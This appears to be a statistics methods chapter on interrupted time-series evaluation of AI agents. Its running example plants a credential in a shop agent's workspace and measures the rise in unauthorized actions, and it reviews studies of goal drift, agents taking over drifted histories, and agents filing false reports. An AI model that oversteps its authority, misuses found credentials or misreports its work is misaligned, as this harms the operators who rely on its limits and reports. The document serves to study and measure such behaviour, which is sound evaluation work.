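With ω = 3 and δ = 0.7, the effect is 3 percentage points in block 41, then 2.1, 1.47 and 1.03 in the next three blocks, and 0.12 by block 50. Its half-life is log(0.5)/log(δ), or 1.9 blocks, which is about a day. Over 20 blocks the effects add up to almost 10 points, an average of 0.5 per block. Each point is 4 of the 400 sampled actions, so the total is about 40 additional unauthorized actions. A straight line fitted to these 20 blocks would get the average right but estimate the jump at 1.5 points, half its true size.

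The textbook chapter *Time Series Regression Models* analyzes air travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001 by combining a one-month pulse with a fading effect, 81% of which carries over from each month to the next. According to the fitted model, the attacks reduced passenger-miles by 31% in September, 20% in October and about 2% a year later.

An effect may also fade partway and then persist. The agent might overstep a lot when it first finds the credential, then settle into occasional misuse. Hamaker and Mulder model this by combining a pulse of size ω₁ with a lasting input of size ω₂, so the effect starts at ω₁ + ω₂ and approaches ω₂/(1 − δ). The denominator is printed as 1 + δ in their article, which must be a misprint. With ω₁ = 2.7, ω₂ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7, the effect falls from 3 points to 2.4, then to 1.98, and approaches 1.

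δ is hard to estimate in these models. Hamaker and Mulder point out that the data usually contain little information about it, and that a longer series doesn't help. Measuring more often while the effect is changing does help. If the half-life is one day, nearly all the information about δ comes from the first few half-day blocks. Because an agent's log contains every action, the researcher can divide this period into shorter blocks and score more actions in each to keep the noise from growing.

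### Choosing the shape in advance

With so many shapes available, one of them will probably fit the random ups and downs after the injection fairly well. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise choosing the shape before looking at the results, based on how the intervention is known to work. Schaffer and colleagues also prefer this, but they accept using the data to choose between several plausible models, with statistics that reward a close fit and penalize extra terms. They also suggest setting a range of possible delays beforehand and using the data to select one. Choosing from the data is more flexible, but trying several options still makes it easier to mistake random variation for an effect.

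In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 153 studies, 139 modeled both a jump and a slope change, but only 21 of the 153 gave a reason for the model they used.

The researcher can base the expected shape of the effect on the temptation's design. A credential that stays in the folder could have a lasting effect, especially if the agent keeps notes. An offer that expires after an hour is more likely to cause a pulse. If the design gives little guidance, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest exploring other data, which for agents could mean a few short trial runs with the same temptation. Without such data, the average gap is the safest main result because it doesn't require the researcher to guess the shape correctly.

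### Models that search for the date of the change

Segmented regression takes the date of the injection as given. The article *Change point model* describes an alternative that can estimate from the data whether, when, and in what respect a series changed.

Cruz, Bender and Ombao (2017), in *A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data*, estimated when patient satisfaction changed in four hospital units that officially reorganized their nursing in July 2010. For each month in a chosen range, their method fits one line before it and another after it, then keeps the month whose lines make the observed scores most likely. In three units, that month came up to six months before the official start. This is plausible because trainees for the new nursing role had already been working there.

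But a method like this always returns a date, even if nothing happened. In two of those three units, neither the jump nor the slope change was statistically significant. Compared with a split at the official date, the search also increased the absolute size of the estimated jump in all three units, from 5.7 to 7.0 points, from 1.8 to 2.8 and from 0.6 to 3.5, as one would expect from a method that picks the date where two lines fit best. Trying several dates also raises the risk of finding a break where there is none, as janhove (2014) explains in *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models*. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is smaller for five dates in one series, because the tests overlap, but it is still above 5%.

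Cruz and colleagues say it may be better to fix the date when the aim is to establish cause and effect. The case for this is even stronger with a planted temptation, because the researcher already knows when the injection and the exposure happened. Nurses and doctors may also change their behavior before a new rule takes effect, but an agent that has heard nothing about the credential cannot react to it early. A search that put the change in block 35 would therefore point to some other cause.

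## How certain the estimate is

The shop agent's average effect of 1.475 points comes from 60 noisy blocks, and a second run of the same agent would probably give a different number. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary between such runs. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the model is right, intervals calculated this way should contain the true effect in 95% of runs. Suppose the blocks scatter around their two fitted lines with a standard deviation of 1 point.

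### Most of the uncertainty comes from projecting the line

If every block deviates from its line independently of the others, the variance of the average effect is the sum of three parts:

variance = 1/20 + 1/40 + 30²/5,330 = 0.050 + 0.025 + 0.169 = 0.244

The 1/20 comes from averaging the 20 later blocks, and the 1/40 comes from estimating the height of the line fitted to the baseline. The last term comes from estimating that line's slope. Its 30 is the distance from the middle of the baseline, block 20.5, to the middle of the later period, block 50.5, and its 5,330 is the sum of the baseline blocks' squared distances from block 20.5. The standard error is the square root of 0.244, or 0.49, so the interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.4.

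The projection accounts for about 80% of this variance. Its slope alone accounts for 69%, because a small error in the slope grows with every block projected. Watching the agent for longer after the injection can therefore make the estimate less certain. With 40 later blocks instead of 20, the standard error of the average effect rises to 0.59. With 80 baseline blocks and 20 later ones, it falls to 0.35.

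Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating effects of health policy interventions using interrupted time-series analyses*, found the same dependence on timing. They simulated 18 years of monthly death rates, based on data from Lithuania, and estimated how many deaths a policy prevented in its first year by projecting the pre-policy data forward. For a small immediate effect, the 95% interval was 196 deaths wide if the policy began in year 5, but 148 if it began in year 13. Taking the effect from a model fitted to the whole series gave narrower intervals, but relied on the model being right. In one test, the effect built up over two years but the model assumed an immediate jump. The true number of deaths prevented in the first year was 1, while the model estimated 45 and the projection estimated −1.

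### Why neighboring blocks are alike

The calculation above assumes that the blocks are independent, but an agent's blocks probably are not. If the shop agent writes in its notes that small refunds need no approval, it may overstep in every block until it deletes the note. A dispute with a supplier can last two days and lead to unauthorized emails throughout. Text in the model's context also carries over from one block to the next. These effects tend to produce positive autocorrelation, in which a block above the trend is usually followed by another above it.

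The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process:

eₜ = ρeₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Each deviation eₜ is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus new, independent noise wₜ. Neighboring blocks then have a correlation of ρ, blocks two apart ρ², and so on. Over a long series, this multiplies the variance of an average by the long-run factor:

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3, rising from 0.49 to about 0.86. The estimated effect is still 1.475, but the interval becomes −0.2 to 3.2. This includes zero, so the data no longer rule out that the credential had no effect. The formula is approximate for a short series, and adding up the correlations for these 60 blocks gives a standard error of 0.80 and an interval of −0.1 to 3.0. As ρ approaches 1, the series turns into a random walk, and the factor grows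 without limit.

### Five ways to handle autocorrelation

Ordinary least squares ignores autocorrelation. Its estimate of the effect is still right on average, but its standard error is too small when the autocorrelation is positive.

The Newey-West method keeps the least-squares estimate and corrects the standard error by adding the correlations observed between nearby residuals. It includes correlations only up to a set number of blocks apart and gives less weight to those between more distant blocks. A common rule sets the limit at 4(n/100)^(2/9), rounded down, which gives three for the shop agent's 60 blocks. The weights are then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Even if the analyst knew the true correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the factor would be only 2.06 instead of 3. The standard error would be 0.71 and the interval 0.1 to 2.9, which excludes zero.

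The Prais-Winsten method is meant to remove the autocorrelation from the data. It fits the lines by least squares and estimates ρ from the residuals. It then subtracts ρ times the previous block's value from each block, does the same to the time and injection variables, and fits the lines again. It repeats these steps until ρ stops changing much. The first block has no earlier block to subtract, so the method rescales it instead of dropping it.

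ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, estimates the lines and the autocorrelation together by maximum likelihood. It can model longer and more complicated dependence, but the analyst has to choose its form.

All these estimates of ρ are biased in short series because the fitted lines follow some of the noise, which makes the residuals smaller and less persistent than the true deviations. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this bias by accounting for the degrees of freedom used to estimate the lines' coefficients. The Satterthwaite adjustment then widens the interval because the standard error is itself uncertain.

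In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (2021), Turner, Forbes and colleagues applied these methods to 34 months of infections in a hospital that began cleaning rooms with bleach after month 10:

| Method | Jump in infections per 1,000 patient-days | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −0.44 | −0.76 to −0.13 | 0.008 |
| Newey-West | −0.44 | −0.71 to −0.17 | 0.002 |
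| Prais-Winsten | −0.42 | −0.75 to −0.09 | 0.014 |
| ARIMA | −0.42 | −0.89 to 0.05 | 0.079 |
| REML | −0.37 | −0.72 to −0.01 | 0.044 |
| REML with Satterthwaite | −0.37 | −0.82 to 0.09 | 0.095 |

The estimates are close together, but an analyst who tried all six could report either a clear effect or an inconclusive one.

It is not unusual for the significance of an effect to depend on the statistical method. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, reanalyzed 190 published series, mostly from public health. Newey-West and REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment gave different results on whether the jump was significant at the 5% level in about 21% of the series, and on whether the slope change was significant in 25%. In nearly all the series where the results for the jump differed, it was significant only under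 Newey-West. So the researcher should choose the method before the injection, along with the outcome and the split point.

### Which method to use

The reanalysis can't show which method was right, because nobody knows the true effects in those series. Turner and colleagues also simulated series with known effects, generating 10,000 for each of 800 scenarios. The series had 6 to 100 points, a break in the middle and autocorrelation from 0 to 0.8. Every method estimated the jump and slope change correctly on average, but most of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. For ordinary least squares with positive autocorrelation, this shortfall grew as the series got longer.

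REML gave the least biased estimates of autocorrelation. With the Satterthwaite adjustment, it was the only method whose confidence intervals reached 95% coverage in moderate to long series with autocorrelation. The intervals were sometimes too wide, which makes real effects harder to detect. Turner and colleagues recommend REML for series of more than about 12 points and ordinary least squares for shorter ones, where every correction for autocorrelation did worse than no correction. They advise having at least 24 points.

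*In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) favors the method in its title. The study simulated 20 patterns of autocorrelation that lasted up to three time points, and compared Prais-Winsten with Newey-West and with ARIMA-type models chosen by software. The coverage of Prais-Winsten's intervals was generally closest to 95%, even though the method assumed the wrong pattern. The two results don't really conflict, because Bottomley and colleagues did not test REML. They also applied the methods to 155 months of Kenyan hospital admissions, where every method estimated that a pneumonia vaccine reduced severe cases by about 27%. The interval was 12% to 40% with ordinary least squares and 6% to 43% with Newey-West, but −2% to 47% with Prais-Winsten, which includes no effect.

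If an agent reads its own notes, its behavior in one block may depend on more than the block before it. Linden (2026), in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors*, simulated series in which each point depends on the last two or three. The simulations compare one treated series with four untreated ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to a single run. When the dependence was strong, Newey-West intervals contained the true change in trend about 80% of the time with 10 periods, but only 45% to 50% with 100, because the number of lags the method used grew too slowly. Prais-Winsten intervals contained it near or above 90% of the time, and assuming dependence on one previous point when the truth was two made little difference. But Prais-Winsten had less power. With dependence on three points, it detected the smallest effect only about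 60% of the time, even with 100 periods.

For the shop agent's 60 blocks, REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment is a reasonable main analysis, with Prais-Winsten as a check. Newey-West is a poor choice if the agent keeps notes for weeks.

### Autocorrelation that is hard to see

Some analysts correct for autocorrelation only if a test detects it. Turner and colleagues recommend against this, based on their simulation of the usual test, Durbin-Watson, which compares each residual with the one before. The test detected a true autocorrelation of 0.2 in only 7% of series with 48 points. It wrongly indicated none in 63% and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points, it detected even an autocorrelation of 0.8 only 26% of the time.

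Estimating the autocorrelation has similar problems. In the 190 published series, Turner and colleagues found a median autocorrelation of 0.20 with REML, but 0.05 with Prais-Winsten and 0.04 with ARIMA. For series with at least 100 points, all three medians were between 0.19 and 0.23, which suggests that Prais-Winsten and ARIMA underestimated the autocorrelation in shorter series.

Scoring only a sample of the agent's actions makes autocorrelation even harder to see. At a share of 3%, sampling noise accounts for about 0.73 of the assumed total variance of 1. This noise is independent between blocks, so only the remaining 0.27 can carry over from one block to the next. An autocorrelation of 0.5 would therefore be too high for the shop agent, unless the researcher scored more actions per block and the agent's behavior varied more.

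Slow variation can still do nearly as much damage. If the part that carries over has an autocorrelation of 0.9, perhaps because it depends on a memory file the agent rarely edits, neighboring blocks have a correlation of only 0.24. Assuming a first-order process would then give a standard error of 0.63 and an interval that excludes zero. The correct standard error is about 0.8, which gives an interval that just includes zero. Plotting the correlations between more distant blocks might reveal the problem, since they would fade much more slowly than the first-order model predicts, but 40 baseline blocks may be too few to show this clearly.

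The temptation could also change the noise. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (Cruz, Gillen and colleagues, 2018) lets the variance and autocorrelation differ before and after the change, because a new way of organizing nursing might make patient satisfaction more consistent as well as higher. An agent that has found a credential might alternate between long quiet stretches and bursts of misuse. Even without such a change, sampling noise rises from about 0.9 percentage points at a share of 3% to 1.2 at 6%, so using a single standard deviation of 1 for the whole run is a simplification.

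### Shares near zero

A straight line fitted to a percentage, and the intervals around it, can go below 0% or above 100%. Linden (2026), in *Proportion Outcomes in Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, reanalyzed a study of a Kenyan hospital that introduced a policy of giving patients antibiotics in the hour before surgery. Few patients received them on time in the 26 weeks before the policy, and nearly all did in the 40 weeks after. The original straight-line model gave six fitted values below zero, and 35 of its 66 intervals included impossible values. The shop agent's share is far enough from zero to avoid this problem, but the share for a rarer behavior might not be.

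Fractional logistic regression avoids impossible fitted values by drawing the line on another scale, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

Any number on this scale converts back to a share between 0% and 100%. The method also works with observed shares of exactly 0% or 100%, which occurred in the Kenyan data.

Changing the scale also changes the counterfactual. On the logit scale, steady drift multiplies the odds by the same amount in each block, so a share rising from near zero rises faster over time. A logit model fitted to the shop agent's baseline projects 5.7% for block 60, compared with 5.0% from the linear model, and the average effect falls from 1.475 points to 1.10. This difference is about a quarter of the estimate, and none of the standard errors above include it. The analyst should decide beforehand whether drift is more likely to add a fixed number of points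 or to multiply the odds, and report both results.

Beta regression also uses the logit scale, but it describes the noise with a beta distribution, in which shares scatter less as they approach 0% or 100%. If the standard deviation is 1 point at a share of 3%, it is 1.4 at 6%. Beta autoregressive regression then adds the dependence between blocks:

logit(expected share in block t) = lineₜ + ρ[logit(observed share in block t − 1) − lineₜ₋₁]

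If the fitted line is at 3% for both the last block and the next one, the last block's actual rate was 4%, and ρ is 0.5, the model predicts about 3.5% for the next block. Linden used this model for monthly shares of opioid prescriptions at the US Veterans Health Administration. The straight-line fit had looked fine, and the original study had not reported checking for autocorrelation. The beta model estimated the autocorrelation at 0.26, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.43.

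A second paper by Linden (2026), *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis*, compares this model with fractional regression and Newey-West standard errors. The table shows how often each method found a change in slope where there was none, which should happen 5% of the time:

| True dependence | Points | Beta autoregressive | Fractional with Newey-West |
|---|---|---|---|
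| One previous point, 0.4 | 100 | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| One previous point, 0.7 | 100 | 13.2% | 35.2% |
| One previous point, 0.7 | 400 | 7.2% | 26.8% |
| Three previous points, strong | 100 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Three previous points, strong | 400 | 23.0% | 62.6% |

The beta model does better in every row, but it had an advantage because Linden generated the data from that model. The simulated series were also much less noisy than the shop agent's. They started around 10% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, while the shop agent's baseline averages 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point. When each value depended strongly on the previous three, even the beta model badly understated the uncertainty.

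The beta model can't handle a share of exactly zero, because the logit of zero is undefined. If the true share were 0.5%, about 13% of blocks with 400 sampled actions would contain no unauthorized action. For series with both zeros and autocorrelation, Linden recommends combining a model that accepts zeros with a method that accounts for the autocorrelation, but the table shows how unreliable one such combination can be. Using longer blocks may be simpler, since fewer of them would have a share of zero.

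### Counts of rare acts

When an act is very rare, the count in each block is a more natural thing to model than the share. Suppose the shop agent files a false report on average once in every 1,000 actions, or 0.4 times per block of 400. About two-thirds of the blocks would have none. If the rate doubled at the injection, the researcher would expect about 16 false reports in the 40 earlier blocks and 16 in the 20 later ones. If the rate hadn't changed, at least 16 of those 32 reports would still fall in the last third of the run about 4% of the time. Even a doubling would therefore give only moderate evidence of a change. This calculation also ignores drift and assumes that false reports don't come in clusters.

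The standard model for counts is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Agents may well break this rule, since one mistaken belief can lead to several false reports in an afternoon. The negative binomial distribution allows for such clusters by adding a term:

variance = μ + μ²/φ

Here μ is the expected count, and a smaller φ means more clustering. With μ = 4 and φ = 2, the variance is 12, three times the Poisson value.

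Clustering makes effects much harder to detect. In *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2019) simulated series of 18 to 96 counts using a log-scale model in which each count could depend on the one before. Without such dependence, a jump of 1 on the log scale, which multiplies the expected count by 2.7, was significant in 98% of Poisson series with 48 counts. For negative binomial series with φ = 2, it was significant in 54% of those with 48 counts and 81% of those with 96. Each percentage comes from 200 simulated series, so it could be off by several percentage points.

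In many of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the chance of detecting an effect increased with the dependence between counts. In their model, a higher count raises the next one, so the same jump leads to a larger total effect when the dependence is positive. The result therefore doesn't mean that autocorrelation is harmless. Liu and colleagues leave the problem of too many zeros for later work. Their model also ignores the number of actions behind each count, which matters if the researcher counts every action and the agent's activity varies. Adding the logarithm of the number of actions to the model, with its coefficient fixed at 1, turns the count into a rate.

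### Power and the length of the run

Power is the chance that an analysis detects a real effect of a given size. If the credential adds 1.475 points, the shop analysis has about 85% power at the 5% level when blocks are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.86, power falls to 41%, and the true effect would have to be about 2.4 points for 80% power. A null result from this run would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had resisted the temptation.

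Cutting the same 30 days into shorter blocks is a tempting solution. Six two-hour blocks for every half-day would give 360 points instead of 60. But blocks that are closer in time are also more alike. A useful measure is the effective number of independent points:

effective number = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With 60 half-day blocks and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent blocks is 20. If the correlation fades exponentially with time, a value of 0.5 between half-days implies 0.89 between two-hour blocks. The effective number for 360 two-hour blocks is then 21, so dividing the same period into six times as many blocks adds almost no information. Ordinary least squares would still treat the blocks as independent and, if the standard deviation stayed at 1, cut the standard error from 0.49 to 0.20. A researcher could meet the 24-point minimum by dividing a single day into hours, but that day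 might contain only one or two of the agent's slow swings in behavior.

Scoring more actions in each block reduces only the sampling noise. Averaging out the slow changes in the agent's own behavior requires a longer run or more runs. Doubling the baseline to 80 half-day blocks would raise the power from 41% to about 69%, assuming the autocorrelation stays at 0.5 and the drift follows the same straight line for all 40 days.

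## When drift or a trend break spoils the projection

The standard errors above show how far noise can move the estimate if the shop agent's drift follows a straight line and would have kept following it. They don't cover the risk that this assumption is wrong. That risk depends on how agents change when nobody injects anything, and there is little evidence on this.

### How agents change without a temptation

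Much of what researchers call drift appears only when something pushes the agent. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. Each agent had one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one setting, emails and news articles nudged the agent toward a competing goal, such as profit. In another, the agent pursued a temporary goal for up to 64 steps before it had to return to its main goal. The main drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested according to the assigned goal fell compared with a run without pressure, averaged over 20 random seeds. With a plainly worded goal, the nudges produced scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced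 the scores considerably.

Longer temporary phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making the right investments in all 240 of its goal-switching runs. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a filler message of the same length, which mostly produced much less drift. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to repeat patterns from their own history, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If they do, one bad decision could make later ones more likely, and a deviation from the trend could persist.

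Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using 10 seeds. Under the same kind of pressure, all of the models drifted very little over 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within 10 steps. All of these takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so other histories might give different results. Still, replacing the model behind a long-running agent could suddenly change the agent's behavior, and the size of the change could depend on what the old model left in the context.

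In both studies, the researchers applied pressure or changed the goal, so neither measures how an undisturbed agent drifts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, come closer, with simulated customers in retail and airline conversations. They also gave models a writing task with increasingly conflicting instructions. They measured how far each model's probabilities for the next words were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and described this divergence, D, with a recurrence:

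Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here gₜ is the systematic change from one turn to the next, which depends on the current divergence, ηₜ is bounded noise, and δₜ is the effect of any reminder of the goal. To estimate where drift settles, they fitted a line to the changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + ηₜ

If b is negative, divergence tends to move toward an equilibrium of −a/b, where the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives an equilibrium of 14.8. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift levels off.

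The fitted slopes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In the autoregressive model from the previous section, ρ equals 1 + b, so a slope of −1 means each turn is independent of the last. Pure noise around a constant would give that slope without any force pulling the model back. The writing task had only eight turns, and in a series that short even a random walk tends to give a negative slope. One fitted slope, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, was −2.44. Taken literally, each deviation would lead to a larger one in the opposite direction, and the divergence would never settle.

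*Prompting Against Persona Drift* found drift that slowed but did not level off before the conversations ended. In its 200 conversations without corrective prompts, the models played students with ADHD, and judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed on a scale from 0 to 54. The average fell from 27.5 at the first of seven checkpoints to 7.6 at the last, dropping roughly 8 points between the first two checkpoints and about 2.4 points per checkpoint after that. A straight line through the first three checkpoints would have projected a final score of about −4, which is below the scale's minimum. An analyst who compared that projection with the actual 7.6 would have found a 12-point effect even though nobody had intervened.

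The two results may not conflict. The paper on persona drift points out that it measured a different kind of change, and that customers in task-oriented conversations may keep reminding the model of its goal. New orders each day might also remind a shop agent of its goal, but the agent's notes could lead it away from that goal.

### Runs lasting days or weeks

Longer runs show more varied patterns. Akkil and colleagues ran a 15-day simulation and plotted the cumulative number of crimes in each world of ten agents. In the world run by Gemini 3 Flash, the total rose almost in a straight line, so the daily rate was roughly constant. In a world with four different models, the total rose quickly and then flattened, so the daily rate must have fallen close to zero. Only three of that world's ten agents survived to the end, which may explain part of the fall. In the Grok world, all the agents were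 dead within four days. The curves show one representative run per world, although repeated runs had similar overall outcomes.

Cumulative totals like these are a poor outcome variable for interrupted time series. They can only rise, and each value includes all the earlier ones, so a sudden fall in the rate looks like a gentle bend. Arike and colleagues' drift scores also accumulate over steps, while Menon and colleagues switched to scoring only the current step so that an agent's recovery would be visible.

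In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks without assigning them tasks. At first, the agents mostly replied to messages. In late April, the operators removed instructions that discouraged independent goals and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-initiated messages then rose steeply. On May 9, the operators began giving each agent $15 a day for its computing costs, and the total number of messages fell while the self-initiated share stayed high. A measure of how much the agents' writing differed from one another's rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then leveled off. The operators changed the system throughout the run, and Masumori and colleagues call the dates of the main changes "temporal, not causal, markers."

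An agent's behavior can also change abruptly without any outside trigger. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for 10 cycles per run, with no task. One agent using OpenAI's o3 first outlined how ant colonies behave, then invented an algorithm based on them, worked out its mathematics, wrote code in cycles 8 and 9, and looked for bugs in cycle 10. An outcome measuring the share of actions spent on code would have jumped in cycle 8, even though nobody had changed anything.

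### What a straight line gets wrong

These studies suggest that a baseline can take several shapes. For each shape except the random walk, which needs a longer explanation, the table shows what happens when an analyst fits a straight line to blocks 1 to 40 and projects it over blocks 41 to 60. These versions of the shop example have no noise, and the temptation has no effect, so the estimate should be zero.

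| Course of the agent's rate | Actual average, blocks 41–60 | Projected average | False effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | Equal to the projection | Equal to the actual average | 0 |
| Rises by 0.1 points per block to 4% in block 20, then stays there | 4.00% | 4.97% | −0.97 |
| Steps from 2% to 4% in block 21 | 4.00% | 5.25% | −1.25 |
| Steps from 2% to 4% in block 36 | 4.00% | 3.23% | +0.77 |
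| 3% on weekdays, 5% on weekends | 3.60% | 3.84% | −0.24 |

If the agent's misbehavior drifts upward and then levels off before the injection, the projected line keeps rising because it was fitted partly to the early increase. A harmless temptation then appears to improve the agent's behavior, and a harmful one looks less harmful than it is. An upward step in the middle of the baseline has a similar effect, because the fit turns the step into a slope. But if the step comes shortly before the injection, few baseline points reflect the new level, so the line runs too low and the temptation looks more harmful than it is.

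The weekend pattern matters little for the average, since the later period includes both weekdays and weekends, but it matters more for the immediate effect. If the run starts on a Monday, the injection falls on a Sunday, and the rate in the first two blocks is 1.3 points above the line. A weekend term in the regression solves this. A monthly cycle is harder because the 20-day baseline is shorter than a month. If the agent cuts corners when it closes the books at the end of the month, the analyst cannot distinguish the effect of the approaching date from a lasting trend.

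A plateau that begins exactly at the injection is even worse, because the baseline data fit a plateau and a continued rise equally well. In the main shop example, the baseline rises steadily through blocks 1 to 40, and the extended line reaches 4.05% in block 41. If drift had leveled off there, the counterfactual would be 4.05% in all 20 blocks after the injection, and the average effect would be 1.95 points instead of 1.475. Collecting more baseline data would not reduce this difference of 0.475 points, which is almost as large as the standard error of 0.49.

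### Why a random walk produces false effects

In a random walk, the agent's underlying rate changes by a random amount in each block and starts the next block from wherever it ended up:

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The steps wₜ average zero, so there is no real trend. But they add up, and over 40 blocks their sum can easily move the rate up or down for a long stretch. A least-squares line fits that accidental slope and extends it. After the injection, the rate continues in a random direction and usually moves away from the line. The projection can still look reliable because the blocks before the injection can all lie close to the line.

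If the shop agent's behavior follows a pure random walk, projecting a straight line from the 40 baseline blocks over the 20 later ones gives an estimated average effect with a standard deviation of 4.1 times the typical step. Carrying the last baseline value forward, which ignores the apparent trend, lowers this to 2.7 times the typical step.

Suppose the shop agent's rate takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, in addition to the independent noise of 1 point assumed earlier. The noise would hide such small steps in a plot, but if the temptation has no effect, they would raise the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.49 to 0.96 points. Ordinary least squares would then find a significant effect in roughly 30% of runs instead of 5%, and about one run in eight would give an estimate at least 1.475 points from zero.

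It isn't clear how often agents behave this way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that models alignment drift as diffusion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. Behavior in the simulation diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions, which the survey gives only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Dongre and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but in very short series. The behavior of an agent that rewrites its own notes could plausibly follow a random walk, because a change in the notes can last until the next rewrite.

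### A projection tested against a randomized experiment

The best way to test whether a projection misleads is to apply it where a randomized experiment has already estimated the effect. Baicker and Svoronos (2019) did this in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, using Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The lottery selected 9,626 of the 24,646 Portland-area entrants in the data. Because winners were chosen at random, comparing them with the other entrants gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect of winning. Over the next year and a half, winners made 0.101 more emergency-department visits per person, an increase of about 10%.

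Baicker and Svoronos then analyzed only the winners, as a researcher without a control group would have to do. Their data covered 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the insurance began. They projected the earlier trend forward, then tried several ways to correct for possible problems.

| Method | Change in visits per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparison | +0.101 | 0.029 |
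| Projected trend | −0.280 | 0.087 |
| Projected trend, adjusted for flu | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| Projected trend, sign-up period modeled separately | −0.069 | 0.083 |
| Projected trend, centered on each winner's notification date | −0.228 | 0.056 |
| Simple before-and-after comparison | +0.037 | 0.012 |

The projection gave a large and statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. Even the simple before-and-after comparison did better.

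The problem was probably how people entered the lottery. Sign-up began in January 2008, two months before the first winners heard from the state. Hospitals may have encouraged uninsured patients to enter, so people who had just been to an emergency department were more likely to be in the data. Visits among the eventual winners rose before the lottery and were especially high in the last five periods. Some of this increase would have faded anyway, but the straight-line projection extended it for another 41 periods. In the regression, the change in slope accounts for about 0.25 of the estimated fall of 0.28 visits, and the immediate drop accounts for the rest.

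Economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip. The name comes from studies of job training, where participants' earnings often fall shortly before they enroll because losing a job is a reason to enroll. A researcher could create the same problem by planting a temptation in a run because the agent has recently been misbehaving. If the misbehavior was a temporary burst, the projection would still extend its rise, and the temptation would seem to have improved the agent's behavior.

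Projections don't always fail as they did in Oregon. Baicker and Svoronos also describe earlier work by Fretheim and colleagues, who reanalyzed randomized trials of nine health-care interventions as interrupted time series. The two methods agreed in all but one case. But agreement meant only that their 95% intervals overlapped, which is more likely when the intervals are wide. The interventions were also local changes, such as computer-based decision support, and were randomly assigned to facilities.

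In the Oregon analysis, all four versions of the projection gave a negative estimate, and three of the estimates were statistically significant. This agreement was not independent evidence, because all four versions shared the same unsuitable baseline. Without the lottery's control group, an analyst might have mistaken the agreement for a sign that the result was reliable.

### Placebo injection dates

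A placebo test can show whether the projection finds effects where there are none. For the shop agent, the researcher could pretend that the injection happened in block 21, fit a line to blocks 1 to 20 and project it over blocks 21 to 40. The estimated effect should be close to zero. The test should use only blocks from before the real injection, because the real effect could appear in the placebo result if later blocks were included.

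The placebo estimate uses half as much baseline, so its standard error is 0.84 points, compared with 0.49 for the real estimate. A false effect would have to exceed about 1.6 points to be statistically significant. In the plateau example from the table, where drift stops in block 20, the placebo estimate would average −1.05 points. The test would detect this only about a quarter of the time, even though the same plateau would bias the real estimate by almost a point. A large placebo effect is a serious warning, but a small one is only weak evidence that the projection is sound.

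Testing several placebo dates gives a better idea of how far projections usually miss. Baicker and Svoronos looked at yearly emergency-department visits per 1,000 people in three states and found many years in which an interrupted time series analysis would show a significant effect, such as 2007 in California and 2009 in Washington. The study of scientific prose described earlier also found a large change at one of its placebo dates.

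If the real estimate is larger than all the placebo estimates, the researcher can treat its rank as a rough p-value. With 19 placebos, the chance of ranking first by luck is 1 in 20. But this assumes that the placebo estimates are independent and as precise as the real one. Forty baseline blocks cannot provide 19 independent tests, because the stretches of blocks used in the tests would overlap almost completely.

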